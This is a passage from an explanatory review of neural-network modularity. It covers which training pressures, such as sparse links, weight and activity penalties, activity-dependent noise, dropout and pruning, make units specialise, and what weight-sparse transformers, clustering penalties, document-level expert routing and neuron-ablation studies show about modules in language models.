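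If the double dissociations were equally clean in all the networks, the sheet would only have arranged specialists that form anyway. If they were cleaner in the networks with a sheet and in those with random partners than in the rest, similarity between units would be the cause and space would not be needed. Only cleaner dissociations with the sheet than with random partners would show that space itself helps to create separate functions. Disabling all the units within a small circle on the sheet would not answer the question, because in a network without a map such a circle contains a mixture of specialists, however separate their functions are.

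## Which penalties on weights and activity separate functions?

Most neural networks have no spatial layout, but researchers can put other pressures on them by limiting the links between two parts of a network, penalising the size of the weights or of the units' activity, or adding noise during training. These pressures have very different effects, even when their formulas look alike.

### Two halves joined by a few links

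The most direct approach is to build the modules in. In the experiment described at the start, Béna and Goodman joined two halves of 100 units, which hardly specialised until fewer than 1 in 100 of the possible cross-links remained. They repeated the test with halves of only 25 units in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2025). Specialisation was still weak when Q was above 0.4 and rose steeply only near the maximum of 0.5.

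The number of cross-links helps explain why the threshold is so extreme. At a Q of 0.4, 11 percent of the possible cross-links remain. Between halves of 25 units, that is about 69 in each direction, far more than the halves need to exchange a single bit. When each half saw only its own digit, specialisation depended mainly on the number of cross-links, whereas Q depends on the fraction of possible cross-links that remain. A Q of 0.49 therefore leaves only about 6 links each way between halves of 25 units, but about 100 between halves of 100.

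Specialisation also depended on the inputs. The halves did not specialise when the two digits were often the same, because either digit was a good clue to the other. They specialised more when each half received letters from a different set, since learning to read one set helps less with reading the other.

When both halves received both digits, specialisation was lower overall and depended mainly on the size of the halves. They divided the work only when they were so small that neither could recognise both digits alone. Specialisation was also lower when the halves competed to give the answer. One half often made all the decisions, so it had to know both digits. Béna and Goodman note that a split between a deciding half and an informing half is arguably a division of labour too, but their measures don't detect it.

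Specialisation also changed while a network was processing a single input. With a still image and many cross-links, it dropped as soon as the halves began to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy images it kept falling, because each step brought new information worth sharing. A measurement at the last step can therefore miss earlier specialisation. The measures covered only the two built-in halves, so they would have missed a functional module that spanned both.

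*On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of linear networks, that a modular design does not guarantee that the modules specialise. Even without cross-links, one module can compute part of another's function. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. Each network had four separate blocks followed by three fully connected layers. When the blocks were one layer deep, the shared layers often computed part of the functions. When the blocks had two or more layers, each block usually computed its whole function.

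Built-in modules can help networks generalize when they match the task. In another experiment by Qian and colleagues, networks learned a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples in two opposite quarters of a disc. Networks with a separate first stage for each input were usually also accurate in the other two quarters, where fully connected networks were much less accurate. In a related test, 2 or 3 of every 20 modular networks learned a different function that fitted the training examples but failed elsewhere.

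### When limited activity separates variables

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, asked when a network gives each variable its own units and when it mixes several variables in one unit. Their main model is a linear network that encodes some variables in the activity of its units and then recovers them exactly. As with the firing rate of a neuron, activity can't be negative. Among the codes that satisfy these conditions, they look for the one that minimises

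mean squared activity + λ × sum of squared weights

Ordinary networks have similar features. Many use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero otherwise, and weight decay is close to a penalty on squared weights.

Take two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, that average zero and each range from −1 to 1. Two separate units can carry s₁ + 1 and s₂ + 1, where the added 1 keeps the activity from going negative. A single mixed unit can carry s₁ + s₂ + b, where b is just large enough to offset the lowest value of the sum. A complete mixed code needs at least one more unit to recover both variables, but the costs can be compared one mixed unit at a time. The mean squared activity is

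Var(s₁) + Var(s₂) + 2 for the two separate units

Var(s₁) + Var(s₂) + b² for the mixed unit

Mixing therefore saves activity only if b² is below 2, or b below about 1.41. If both variables are sometimes −1 at once, b must be 2 and b² is 4, so separate units use less activity. If the data instead fill a square with its corners cut off, so that the sum never falls below −1.2, b only has to be 1.2 and b² is 1.44, so mixing uses less activity.

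Dorrell and colleagues prove an exact condition for any set of data. With two variables, the best code is modular if and only if, for every pair of non-zero weights w₁ and w₂,

[min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)]² + 2w₁w₂⟨s₁s₂⟩ > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

The angle brackets denote an average over the data. Each variable has its mean subtracted, and its sign is chosen so that its maximum is at least as far from zero as its minimum.

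In the example, the data can be plotted with s₁ on one axis and s₂ on the other. The best code is modular if a rubber band stretched around the points would enclose a circle of radius 1 around the centre. A full square of data meets this condition, and cutting off a corner makes no difference until the cut reaches the circle.

Earlier theory by Whittington and colleagues (2023) covered only statistically independent variables, but modularity requires much less than independence. Suppose both variables take only the values −1 and 1 and agree 90 percent of the time. Their correlation is 0.8, yet all four combinations occur. The mixed unit that benefits most from this correlation carries the difference s₁ − s₂. It needs an offset of 2, so its penalty beyond the two variances is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4, which is still more than the 2 for separate units. Conversely, mixing can be better even for nearly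 independent variables if one corner of their range is missing. In one of the researchers' examples, removing a single data point switched the best code from modular to mixed.

They also tested the idea in networks with ReLU units. One network received a nine-by-nine image with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. With penalties on activity and weights, separate units encoded region and position. Without these penalties, the units mixed the two. Removing examples from one corner of the range also produced mixed units. Repeating some examples instead made region and position just as dependent but kept every combination in the data, and the units mixed them less.

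The condition may also explain an apparent conflict between two 2019 studies of grid cells. Boccara and colleagues found that the cells' firing patterns warped towards rewards, while Butler and colleagues found that the patterns rotated but still encoded only location. In the first study, the possible reward sites were fixed for the day, so some combinations of location and reward never occurred. In the second, rewards appeared in random places during some periods, so every combination was possible. In simulations by Dorrell and colleagues, networks kept location and reward in separate units unless every room they trained in had fixed reward sites.

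A related result is that networks producing two regular waves put them in separate units unless one frequency is a whole-number multiple of the other. For example, cos 2t is always 1 when cos t is 1 or −1, so the pair never reaches two of the four corners of its range. The researchers use this result to explain why grid cells with different spacings form separate modules. Their theory is about which code uses the least energy, whereas the peak-selection model of Khona and colleagues describes how such modules could form in tissue.

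The exact theory assumes that the network recovers every variable perfectly, even for very rare combinations of values. In a test with four combinations, one of which occurred 1 percent of the time, the network separated the variables only when the penalty on errors was high enough. With a lower penalty, it made errors on the rare combination and mixed the variables. Most of these experiments measured which variables each unit encodes but did not ablate any units.

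### Why L2 does not favour separate units

In this theory, only the activity penalty determines whether units are separate or mixed, and λ does not appear in the condition. For a given signal strength, the weight cost is lowest whenever the directions that encode the variables are at right angles. Separate units satisfy this, but so do two units that carry s₁ + s₂ and s₁ − s₂. The L2 penalty in this model therefore favours separate subspaces, and the activity penalty determines whether they line up with single units.

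Qian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by studying noise. Suppose that each hidden unit's activity h has random noise with variance σ²|h|^α, where α determines how the noise grows with activity. A weight W multiplies the noise by W and its variance by W². In a network with one hidden layer, the expected increase in squared error is therefore

σ² Σ W² |h|^α

where the sum runs over all weights from hidden units to outputs. If α is 0, the noise is additive, meaning that it has the same size whatever the activity. The expression is then σ² Σ W², which is an L2 penalty on those weights.

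The L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, stays the same when the hidden units are rotated, meaning replaced by mixtures of one another at right angles. Suppose that one unit carries x₁, another carries x₂, and each sends its value to its own output with a weight of 1. The squares of these two weights add up to 2. Now let the units carry (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 instead. Recovering x₁ and x₂ takes four output weights instead of two, each about 0.71 or −0.71, but their squares also add up to 2.

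The argument is exact for linear networks. In a ReLU network, such a rotation changes what the network computes, so the symmetry of the penalty does not by itself prove that training will ignore modules. To test this, the researchers trained fully connected networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on the task with four unrelated functions. The inputs varied independently between −2 and 2. Neither additive noise nor an L2 penalty produced separate pathways for the four functions.

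### Noise that grows with activity

When the noise grew with activity, the same networks split into four pathways, one for each function. They did so both with α = 1, which resembles the variability of real neurons, and with α = 2, where the typical size of the noise is proportional to the activity. The researchers detected the pathways by grouping units with similar incoming weights.

They then replaced the noise with a fixed penalty, the weighted-activity penalty. For α = 2 it is

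Σ W² h²

summed over every weight W and the activity h of the unit that sends the signal. This penalty also produced four pathways without any noise. A penalty on activity alone, Σ h², did so too, but left some units permanently inactive. Under the weighted version, a unit with very small outgoing weights adds almost nothing to the penalty, so it can stay active and become useful later.

Noise that grows with activity does not separate functions by itself. In the rotated example, the squared activities of the two mixed units add up to x₁² + x₂², as they do for separate units, so α = 2 favours neither design. A linear network trained with this noise did not become modular.

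With α = 1, whether the penalty is lower for separate or mixed units depends on the inputs. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, the penalty is proportional to 1 for separate units and 1.41 for mixed ones. If both inputs are 1, it is proportional to 2 for separate units and 1.41 for mixed ones. The noise therefore favours modules in a linear network when only one input is active at a time, and a simulation with such inputs confirmed this.

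For other inputs, the type of unit matters. The four-function networks used a version of ReLU that passes a small fraction of each negative input. Networks with sigmoid or tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs, were less modular under the weighted-activity penalty. Qian and colleagues had predicted this because a flat response weakens the penalty's effect on the incoming weights, though their analysis of the nonlinear case is only approximate.

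The theory of Dorrell and colleagues may partly explain why penalties on activity separated the functions when L2 did not. A unit whose activity can't go far below zero needs an offset, and a mixed unit often needs a larger one. The four inputs also varied independently over their full ranges, so every extreme combination was possible.

Separating the functions also took a lot of data. The number of examples needed grew exponentially with the number of functions, D. To learn that an output ignores an input, a network needs examples close enough together to show what happens when that input changes. If about m points are enough to cover one input, the required number grows roughly as

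D × mᴰ

With m = 10, this is 200 examples for two functions and 40,000 for four, up to a constant factor. A learner that already knew how the task divided could learn each function separately and would need only about m examples. The penalty therefore helps a network find modules but does not remove the need for data.

Stronger noise made networks with few parameters for the task more modular but less accurate, even when the researchers tested them without noise. The main experiments used a moderate noise level to balance the two effects. The researchers introduced the fixed penalty partly to avoid the loss of accuracy, but they measured the trade-off only for noise.

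With enough training data, networks trained with the weighted-activity penalty became modular, and as they did, they came to handle noise better than networks trained with L2. In a mixed network, an output may depend on irrelevant inputs through several routes that normally cancel out, and noise disrupts this cancellation.

The penalty still allowed mixing where the task required it. In one version of the task, the second and third functions each needed a combination of two inputs. The network combined those inputs in the first layer and kept four separate pathways after that. In another version, two of the outputs combined the results of two functions, and the network kept the pathways separate until the last layer.

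### Clusters in trained and pruned networks

Ordinary training can also produce some grouping in the weights. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, measured this with a score called n-cut. The method divides a network into k groups and calculates

n-cut = Σ (weight of links leaving a group) / (total weight of link ends in that group)

where the sum runs over the groups and the sign of each weight is ignored. Dividing n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's link weight that leaves the group, so a lower score means clearer groups. For comparison, Filan shuffled the weights within each layer. A network that scores lower than its shuffled copies has more grouping than the sizes of its weights alone would produce.

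In the main experiments, Filan trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units to recognise handwritten digits or clothing. Filan compared dropout, L1, L2 and no regularisation, each with and without pruning, which removed the weakest 90 percent of weights during further training. None of these conditions penalised activity.

Pruned networks were only slightly more clusterable than chance. When digit networks trained without dropout were divided into ten groups, their average n-cut was 7.14, compared with 7.40 for their shuffled copies. This means that, on average, 71 percent of a group's link weight left the group, compared with 74 percent in the copies. Dropout lowered the trained networks' share to 67 percent. The difference is reliable, because all ten networks in each condition had lower n-cuts than all 320 of their shuffled copies. But these groups are much less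 separate than the pathways that noise produced in the four-function networks.

Before pruning, L1 and L2 also made the groups clearer, but they reduced the networks' advantage over their shuffled copies. Much of the improvement in clarity therefore came from the sizes of the weights. Dropout made the groups clearer and increased the advantage over shuffled copies. This agrees with the experiments by Qian and colleagues, in which dropping 5 percent of units at random also produced four pathways. Dropping a unit changes its activity by the full amount h, so dropout noise grows with activity in the same way as noise with α = 2. Lange and colleagues found that dropout can raise Q by creating near-copies of units, but redundancy alone wouldn't sort units by function.

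The pattern varied with the type of network. In small convolutional networks, L2 increased both kinds of clusterability before pruning, but pruning gave no advantage over shuffled copies. In larger convolutional networks trained on small photographs, an advantage over shuffled copies usually appeared only with both dropout and pruning. Filan also examined six networks from other researchers, trained on the large image collection ImageNet, and all six were more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

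One result seems to conflict with the finding that L2 does not produce modules. Filan trained networks to compute 512 polynomials of two inputs, with many of the polynomials sharing terms. Without pruning, L2 gave an n-cut of 8.1 with 12 groups, compared with 9.9 for shuffled copies. Without any penalty, the n-cut was 9.8, compared with 10.2 for shuffled copies. L2 clearly increased the grouping here, but it also tripled the test error.

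But the two studies measure different things. Even in these L2 networks, an average of 68 percent of a group's link weight was on links to units outside the group, so an L2 penalty can produce some grouping without dividing a network into independent pathways. In some other runs, L2 left small groups of units nearly disconnected from the rest. This brought n-cut close to zero, and Filan retrained those networks because the score did not reflect most of their structure.

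Learning seems to produce some grouping of this kind even when there are no separate functions to learn. Filan trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels, a task with no meaningful parts. All ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than their shuffled copies when the data set was small enough to memorise, but none were when it was too large.

Filan also tested what the groups do by ablating them and by finding the inputs that activate them most. Some groups, but not all, mattered more to accuracy or responded more consistently to particular features than random groups of the same size in the same layer. These comparisons indicate that some groups have a functional role, but they don't establish a double dissociation.

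### The pressures compared

| Penalty or constraint | Effect on structure | Effect on function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few links between two halves | Two modules by design | Weak specialisation until very few links remain | Béna and Goodman; small recurrent networks |
| L2 or additive noise | No separate pathways for four functions; L2 increases grouping in some networks | In a linear model, L2 favours separate subspaces but not separate units | Qian and colleagues; Dorrell and colleagues; Filan |
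| L1 without distance | Fewer links; clearer groups before pruning, but less advantage over shuffled copies in digit networks | No direct test in these studies | Qian and colleagues; Filan |
| Activity and L2 penalties with non-negative units | Units sort by variable if the joint range is wide enough | Each unit encodes one variable; few ablation tests | Dorrell and colleagues; proof for linear networks and small simulations |
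| Noise that grows with activity, or the weighted-activity penalty | Four pathways, given ReLU-type units and enough data | Each pathway computes one function; the penalty improves resistance to noise | Qian and colleagues; small networks with a separable task |
| Dropout | Four pathways in one task; often clearer groups in image networks | Can also create redundant copies | Qian and colleagues; Filan; Lange and colleagues |
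| Pruning | Fewer links; slightly more grouping than chance in fully connected networks, but not in small convolutional ones | Only some groups matter more than random ones | Filan |

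## What happens when the pressure is added to language models?

Researchers have tried most of these penalties only on small networks, often with tasks that divide neatly into parts. Language is a harder test because nobody knows in advance which parts a language model should have. Several teams have still added a pressure toward modularity to transformers. Some limit the number of connections, some penalise connections between groups of units, and some make related tokens use the same part of the model.

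### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while holding almost all the weights at zero. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Zeroed weights still received updates, so a weight could return if its update was large enough. The number of weights kept fell gradually over the first half of training, and the sparsest models ended with only about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. A milder rule held about three quarters of the activations at zero.

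Unlike an L1 penalty, this rule directly limits the number of links. But it doesn't determine which links remain, so it favours units with few partners rather than separate groups of units.

To see what the limit achieved, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched the trained model for the smallest circuit that could do it. The search gives every node an on/off switch, where a node is a single neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. Switching a node off fixes its activity at its average over the training data. The search adjusts the switches, but not the weights, to reduce both the error on the task and the number of nodes left on. The target is a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 percent for the correct token.

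Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely reduced performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

Part of the difference may arise because Gao and colleagues measure size by counting links. Ten nodes that feed ten others have 100 links in a dense model, even if few of them matter, and perhaps a handful in a sparse one. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, counted nodes instead. On two of three tasks, sparse models still had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and the difference was smaller.

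### A circuit that closes strings

In Python, a string must close with the same kind of quote that opened it, single or double. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for this task has 12 nodes and 9 links.

The first step happens in an early layer that processes each token separately. One neuron there is active for an opening quote of either kind, so it marks where the string began. Another has a positive activation for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote, so it indicates the type of quote.

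The second step uses an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each earlier token supplies a key and a value, and the current token supplies a query. The better a key matches the query, the more of that token's value the head copies. In this circuit, the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The query is nearly constant, so the head always attends to the opening quote and copies its type. A positive result makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative one makes a closing single quote more likely.

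Another circuit determines whether a list in square brackets needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and treats a high average as a sign of a list within a list. This method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 0.05, the same as one among 20, so a long nested list looks like a shorter flat one. Gao and colleagues tested this prediction on the complete model, which did make the error, as did dense models of similar ability. Studying the circuit had therefore revealed a real weakness in the complete model, and apparently one that ordinary models share.

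### When a circuit misrepresents the model

Other circuits are less trustworthy. Drori trained sparse models on simple stories and used a similar search to find circuits of about 10 nodes that chose between "he" and "she" after a name. Drori then tried a nonsensical task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with over 95 percent accuracy. Switching off enough nodes can therefore create a new behaviour instead of exposing an existing one.

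A test with two names shows how this can mislead. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ...", the next word should be "him", to match the first name. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. The complete model can't have relied on that shortcut, because it was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender. But many of the 77 searches that reached the target accuracy found circuits that almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

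Some nodes also changed their role. One node distinguished questions from other sentences in the pruned model but not in the complete one.

These results count against the search method, not against sparse training. Drori also set the unwanted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but suspects in hindsight that averages would have been more faithful. The claim that sparse models have much smaller circuits still needs to be retested with a stricter search.

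### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested whether a short description can predict when a single weight matters, without searching for circuits. They removed one weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe what those places had in common. Each description was a small computer program, so they could check it automatically.

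To score a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied and calculated

recovery = (L_off − L_f) / (L_off − L₀)

where L₀ is the model's normal loss, L_off is its loss without the weight, and L_f is its loss with the weight restored only in the described places. A perfect description has a recovery of 1. The same calculation for all the other places should give 0. A weight passed if the first number was at least 0.75, the second was at most 0.25, and the description covered no more than half of the text. In the Python model, for example, one weight mattered only at the words "import" and "from".

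The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the description | On new text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

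The two story models make the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and learned from the same text. Sparse training raised the share of weights with a reliable description about sixfold. But at least 85 percent of the non-zero weights in each sparse model still had none. Some of these weights may have had a simple role that the descriptions could not capture, because they referred only to nearby tokens and not to meaning. The percentages also depended heavily on which language model wrote the descriptions, but the ranking of the four models did not.

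### Whether small circuits are modules

A small circuit shows that a few nodes are enough for one task. A module must also have few links to the rest of the network, and damaging it must not impair other tasks. The string-closing circuit doesn't clearly meet either condition. Its four main components have 41 links, but the circuit uses only 9, so most of them serve some other purpose. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 links to the rest of the model.

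Gao and colleagues report ablations that measure the damage to the circuit's own task. To show a double dissociation, they would have to disable the string-closing circuit and check that the model can still count brackets, then do the reverse. They acknowledge that in harder tasks, concepts remain spread over several nodes that also do other work. Sparse weights make a computation easier to trace, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they divide a language model into modules.

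Small circuits don't require sparse weights. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) instead limited activity in a small story-writing model, so that only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active for any token. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons almost fully reproduced the model's prediction, and the median circuit had 12. These sizes are not comparable with those of Gao and colleagues, because each circuit explains a single prediction rather than a whole task and the count leaves out the attention heads.

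This method needs a wider model. A dense model reached the same loss with an eighth as many neurons per layer. But the width needed grew slowly as activity became sparser. According to a formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to 35 models, keeping the loss constant while cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 requires layers only about 2.3 times as wide.

### The cost of sparse weights, and bridges to dense models

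Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that AI chips are designed to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so zeros scattered through a matrix save little work. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

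A wider model with the same number of non-zero weights predicted code better and had smaller circuits, which suggests that scale helps. But Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits easy to understand beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes both scale and cost as unsolved problems.

Because of this drawback, Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges that translate the activity at each stage of one model into activity at the same stage of the other. They trained for accurate translation, but they also ran one model up to some stage, translated its activity, let the other model finish, and trained the result to match the dense model's own prediction.

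In one test, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They set the sparse model's channel for quote type to its value for a single quote, then translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used models with only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. A successful translation shows that the dense model contains the same information, but it may still store and use that information in a tangled way.

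### Penalising connections between clusters

A limit on the number of weights doesn't favour any particular grouping of units. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, added a penalty that does, which they called an enmeshment loss. It pushes a network to form clusters of units that don't interact. In a longer study that included language models, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, scored each weight matrix by

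C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

and trained the network to minimise its prediction error minus λC.

Suppose each cluster in the two-by-two example contains one input and its own output. The modular solution then has a C of 1, while the tangled solution, with four weights of ½, has a C of 0.5, the value expected by chance with two clusters. Shrinking all the weights equally leaves C unchanged, so raising it requires moving weight from links between clusters to links inside them.

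Networks trained without this term had little of this structure. The 2024 study describes pretrained models as highly unclusterable. In the later study, the best division of an image network into two clusters that an algorithm found had a C of only about 0.6, meaning that around 40 percent of the squared weight ran between the clusters. The language model Pythia-70m gave similar results.

Training with the term easily changed the wiring. Golechha and colleagues could divide the units into equal blocks in advance, rather than search for good clusters, because training fitted the computation to the blocks. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly while C reached 1 in every part of it. In an image network, the circuits for recognising each type of object also became smaller; without the term, they had 61 percent more parameters on average.

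It is much less clear that the clusters took on different jobs. The 2025 study at first reported that they did, because most predictions in a version of GPT-2 with four clusters appeared to need only one or two of them. But the study had counted the clusters that failed to make a prediction when the other three were off. If only one cluster fails, each of the other three can make the prediction alone, which is a sign of redundancy rather than specialisation. In a revised abstract, Golechha and colleagues report that clustered models form smaller circuits but do not show more task specialisation. Golechha also withdrew the preprint of the 2024 study.

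As in the experiments by Béna and Goodman, separating the wiring did not ensure that the parts did separate work. In the GPT-2 run that trained all layers together, the term applied only to the weights leading into the blocks that process each token separately, so the attention heads could still mix information from different clusters.

### Making a document share its experts

A mixture of experts already consists of separate parts, but an ordinary router chooses experts for each token independently, so a single document may use nearly all of them. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) instead requires all the tokens in a document to choose from the same pool of experts during training. Each layer of the model has 128 experts, and each token uses 8 of them, including one that processes every token.

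The program forms the pool by averaging the router's preferences over the document and keeping the experts with the highest averages. Suppose there are four experts, the pool holds two, and each token uses one. If a document's two tokens have preferences (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0) and (0.2, 0.3, 0, 0.5), the averages are (0.4, 0.3, 0.05, 0.25), so the pool contains the first two experts. The second token would normally use the fourth expert but now has to use the second. The document's subject thus influences the routing of every token in it.

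No one has to label the documents by subject. The pool size varies at random between documents, because a model trained with a single size worked poorly with any other. Wang and colleagues also had to change load balancing, the standard rule that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. When the rule applied to only a few documents at a time, it pushed each document's tokens towards different experts, so they applied it across many documents instead.

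EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. Wang and colleagues compared it with an ordinary mixture of experts of the same design, trained on the same data. For each subject in a set of school and university tests, they kept the experts that the router used most and deleted the others. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point and the ordinary model's by about 10. With an eighth left, the scores fell by about 3 and 15 points. A more advanced method of choosing experts did not solve this problem for the ordinary model, which suggests that the division has to develop during training.

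EMO's experts also specialised in different things from the ordinary model's. Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by which experts the router preferred for them. In the ordinary model, the groups corresponded to types of word, such as prepositions or definite articles. In EMO, they corresponded to subjects, such as health, news reporting or American politics. A text about medicine contains prepositions and articles like any other text, so it needs most of the ordinary model's experts but only a few of EMO's.

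Of the methods that leave the division to training, EMO comes closest to producing usable modules in a language model. Its groups of experts can be improved separately to some extent. When Wang and colleagues trained 32 experts further on their own and put them back, the full model got better, though not as good as the 32 experts were alone. But these tests mainly show that a group of experts is sufficient for its subject, not that deleting the mathematics experts would leave the model's performance on history intact. All subjects also still share the attention heads and the expert that processes every token.

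EMO also performs nearly as well as standard training. Across five groups of tests, the complete model scored about 1 point lower on average than the ordinary one. It was slightly ahead on one group and behind by at most 1.9 points on the other four. It is unknown whether the gap stays this small in much larger models, such as some current mixtures of experts with hundreds of billions of parameters.

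Developers can also assign skills to regions by hand through gradient routing, in which the label on each piece of training data determines which parts of the network it updates. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) used it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* to give subjects such as virology and cybersecurity their own small modules, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. In a smaller test on stories, the model kept its performance on the topics of enabled modules and performed worse on those of disabled modules, which amounts to a double dissociation. On the remaining stories, it performed as well as an ordinary model trained with 94 percent of the computation.

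## Do ordinary language models form modules without any penalty?

Ordinary training doesn't penalise a language model for dense wiring or for lacking separate clusters, but smaller networks have sometimes specialised without such a penalty. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on many cognitive tasks at once and found that groups of units served particular tasks. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues trained convolutional networks to recognise both faces and objects, and the networks split into one part for faces and another for objects. Han and colleagues, who describe both studies, looked for a similar division in large language models. Their results are the best evidence so far that these models form modules without a penalty.

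### Finding the neurons that matter for a task

Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks from four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain. Eight tasks test language, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Twenty test formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and short computer programs. Nine test physical reasoning, such as judging whether an object floats, and nine test social reasoning, such as judging how someone feels after losing a competition. The six models have between 24 and 123 billion parameters and come from four families.

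Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ slightly but have different correct answers. "The keys on the table" must continue with "are", while "The key on the table" must continue with "is". To find the neurons that produce this difference, Han and colleagues used attribution patching. This method estimates how much the model's answer would change if one neuron took the activity it has on the other prompt. The score of a neuron is

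(activity on the original prompt − activity on the alternative prompt) × gradient

The gradient is how much the model's preference for the original answer rises per unit of extra activity in that neuron. If a neuron's activity is 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and its gradient is 0.2, its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron that responds to "keys" but has no influence on the verb has a gradient of zero, so its score is zero. Changing the neurons one at a time would be more accurate, but it would take a separate run for each of more than a million neurons. Attribution patching scores them all at once by assuming that the preference changes in proportion to the change in each neuron's activity.

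For each task, the researchers kept the 0.1 percent of neurons with the highest scores (1,311 to 2,523 neurons, depending on the model). They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9 percent for tasks from the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks from different domains. Two sets of 2,000 neurons would therefore share about 460 neurons within a domain and about 120 across domains.

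A clustering program given only these overlaps sorted the tasks into four groups that closely matched the four domains. Arithmetic problems written in digits also used many of the same neurons as those written in words, although the prompts look quite different.

### Ablating one task's neurons during another

A high score is only an estimate, so Han and colleagues tested the neurons by ablation. They took the top neurons for one task, ran the model on a different task, and replaced those neurons' activity with what it would have been on the alternative prompt. Across all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

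| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

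Language separates most cleanly from the other domains. Ablating the language neurons hardly affected reasoning, and ablating the neurons for other domains lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.4 points. Together, these results form a double dissociation. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker, because the effect of ablating its neurons did not differ significantly between social reasoning tasks and other tasks.

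The dissociation also appeared in ordinary text. Han and colleagues asked one model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. With its language neurons switched off, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. Switching off its physical-reasoning neurons instead left its sentences well formed but its conclusions wrong.

### Ruling out vocabulary, and the appeal to interference

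Tasks in the same domain might activate the same neurons just because they share vocabulary. Han and colleagues therefore grouped the tasks by prompt similarity, using four measures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the four domains, the best of these measures scored 0.39, while neuron overlap scored 0.78.

They also applied the method to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. It answered both prompts correctly in 77 percent of the language pairs, but in no more than 9 percent of the pairs in any reasoning domain. Its overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with an average of 4.4 times in the large models. Leaving out the language tasks reduced GPT-2's ratio to 1.6, so it separated language from the other domains but hardly separated the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

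This makes it unlikely that the choice of tasks alone creates the four groups. It is weaker evidence that modules develop along with ability, since GPT-2 also differs from the large models in size and training text, and was not later trained to follow instructions.

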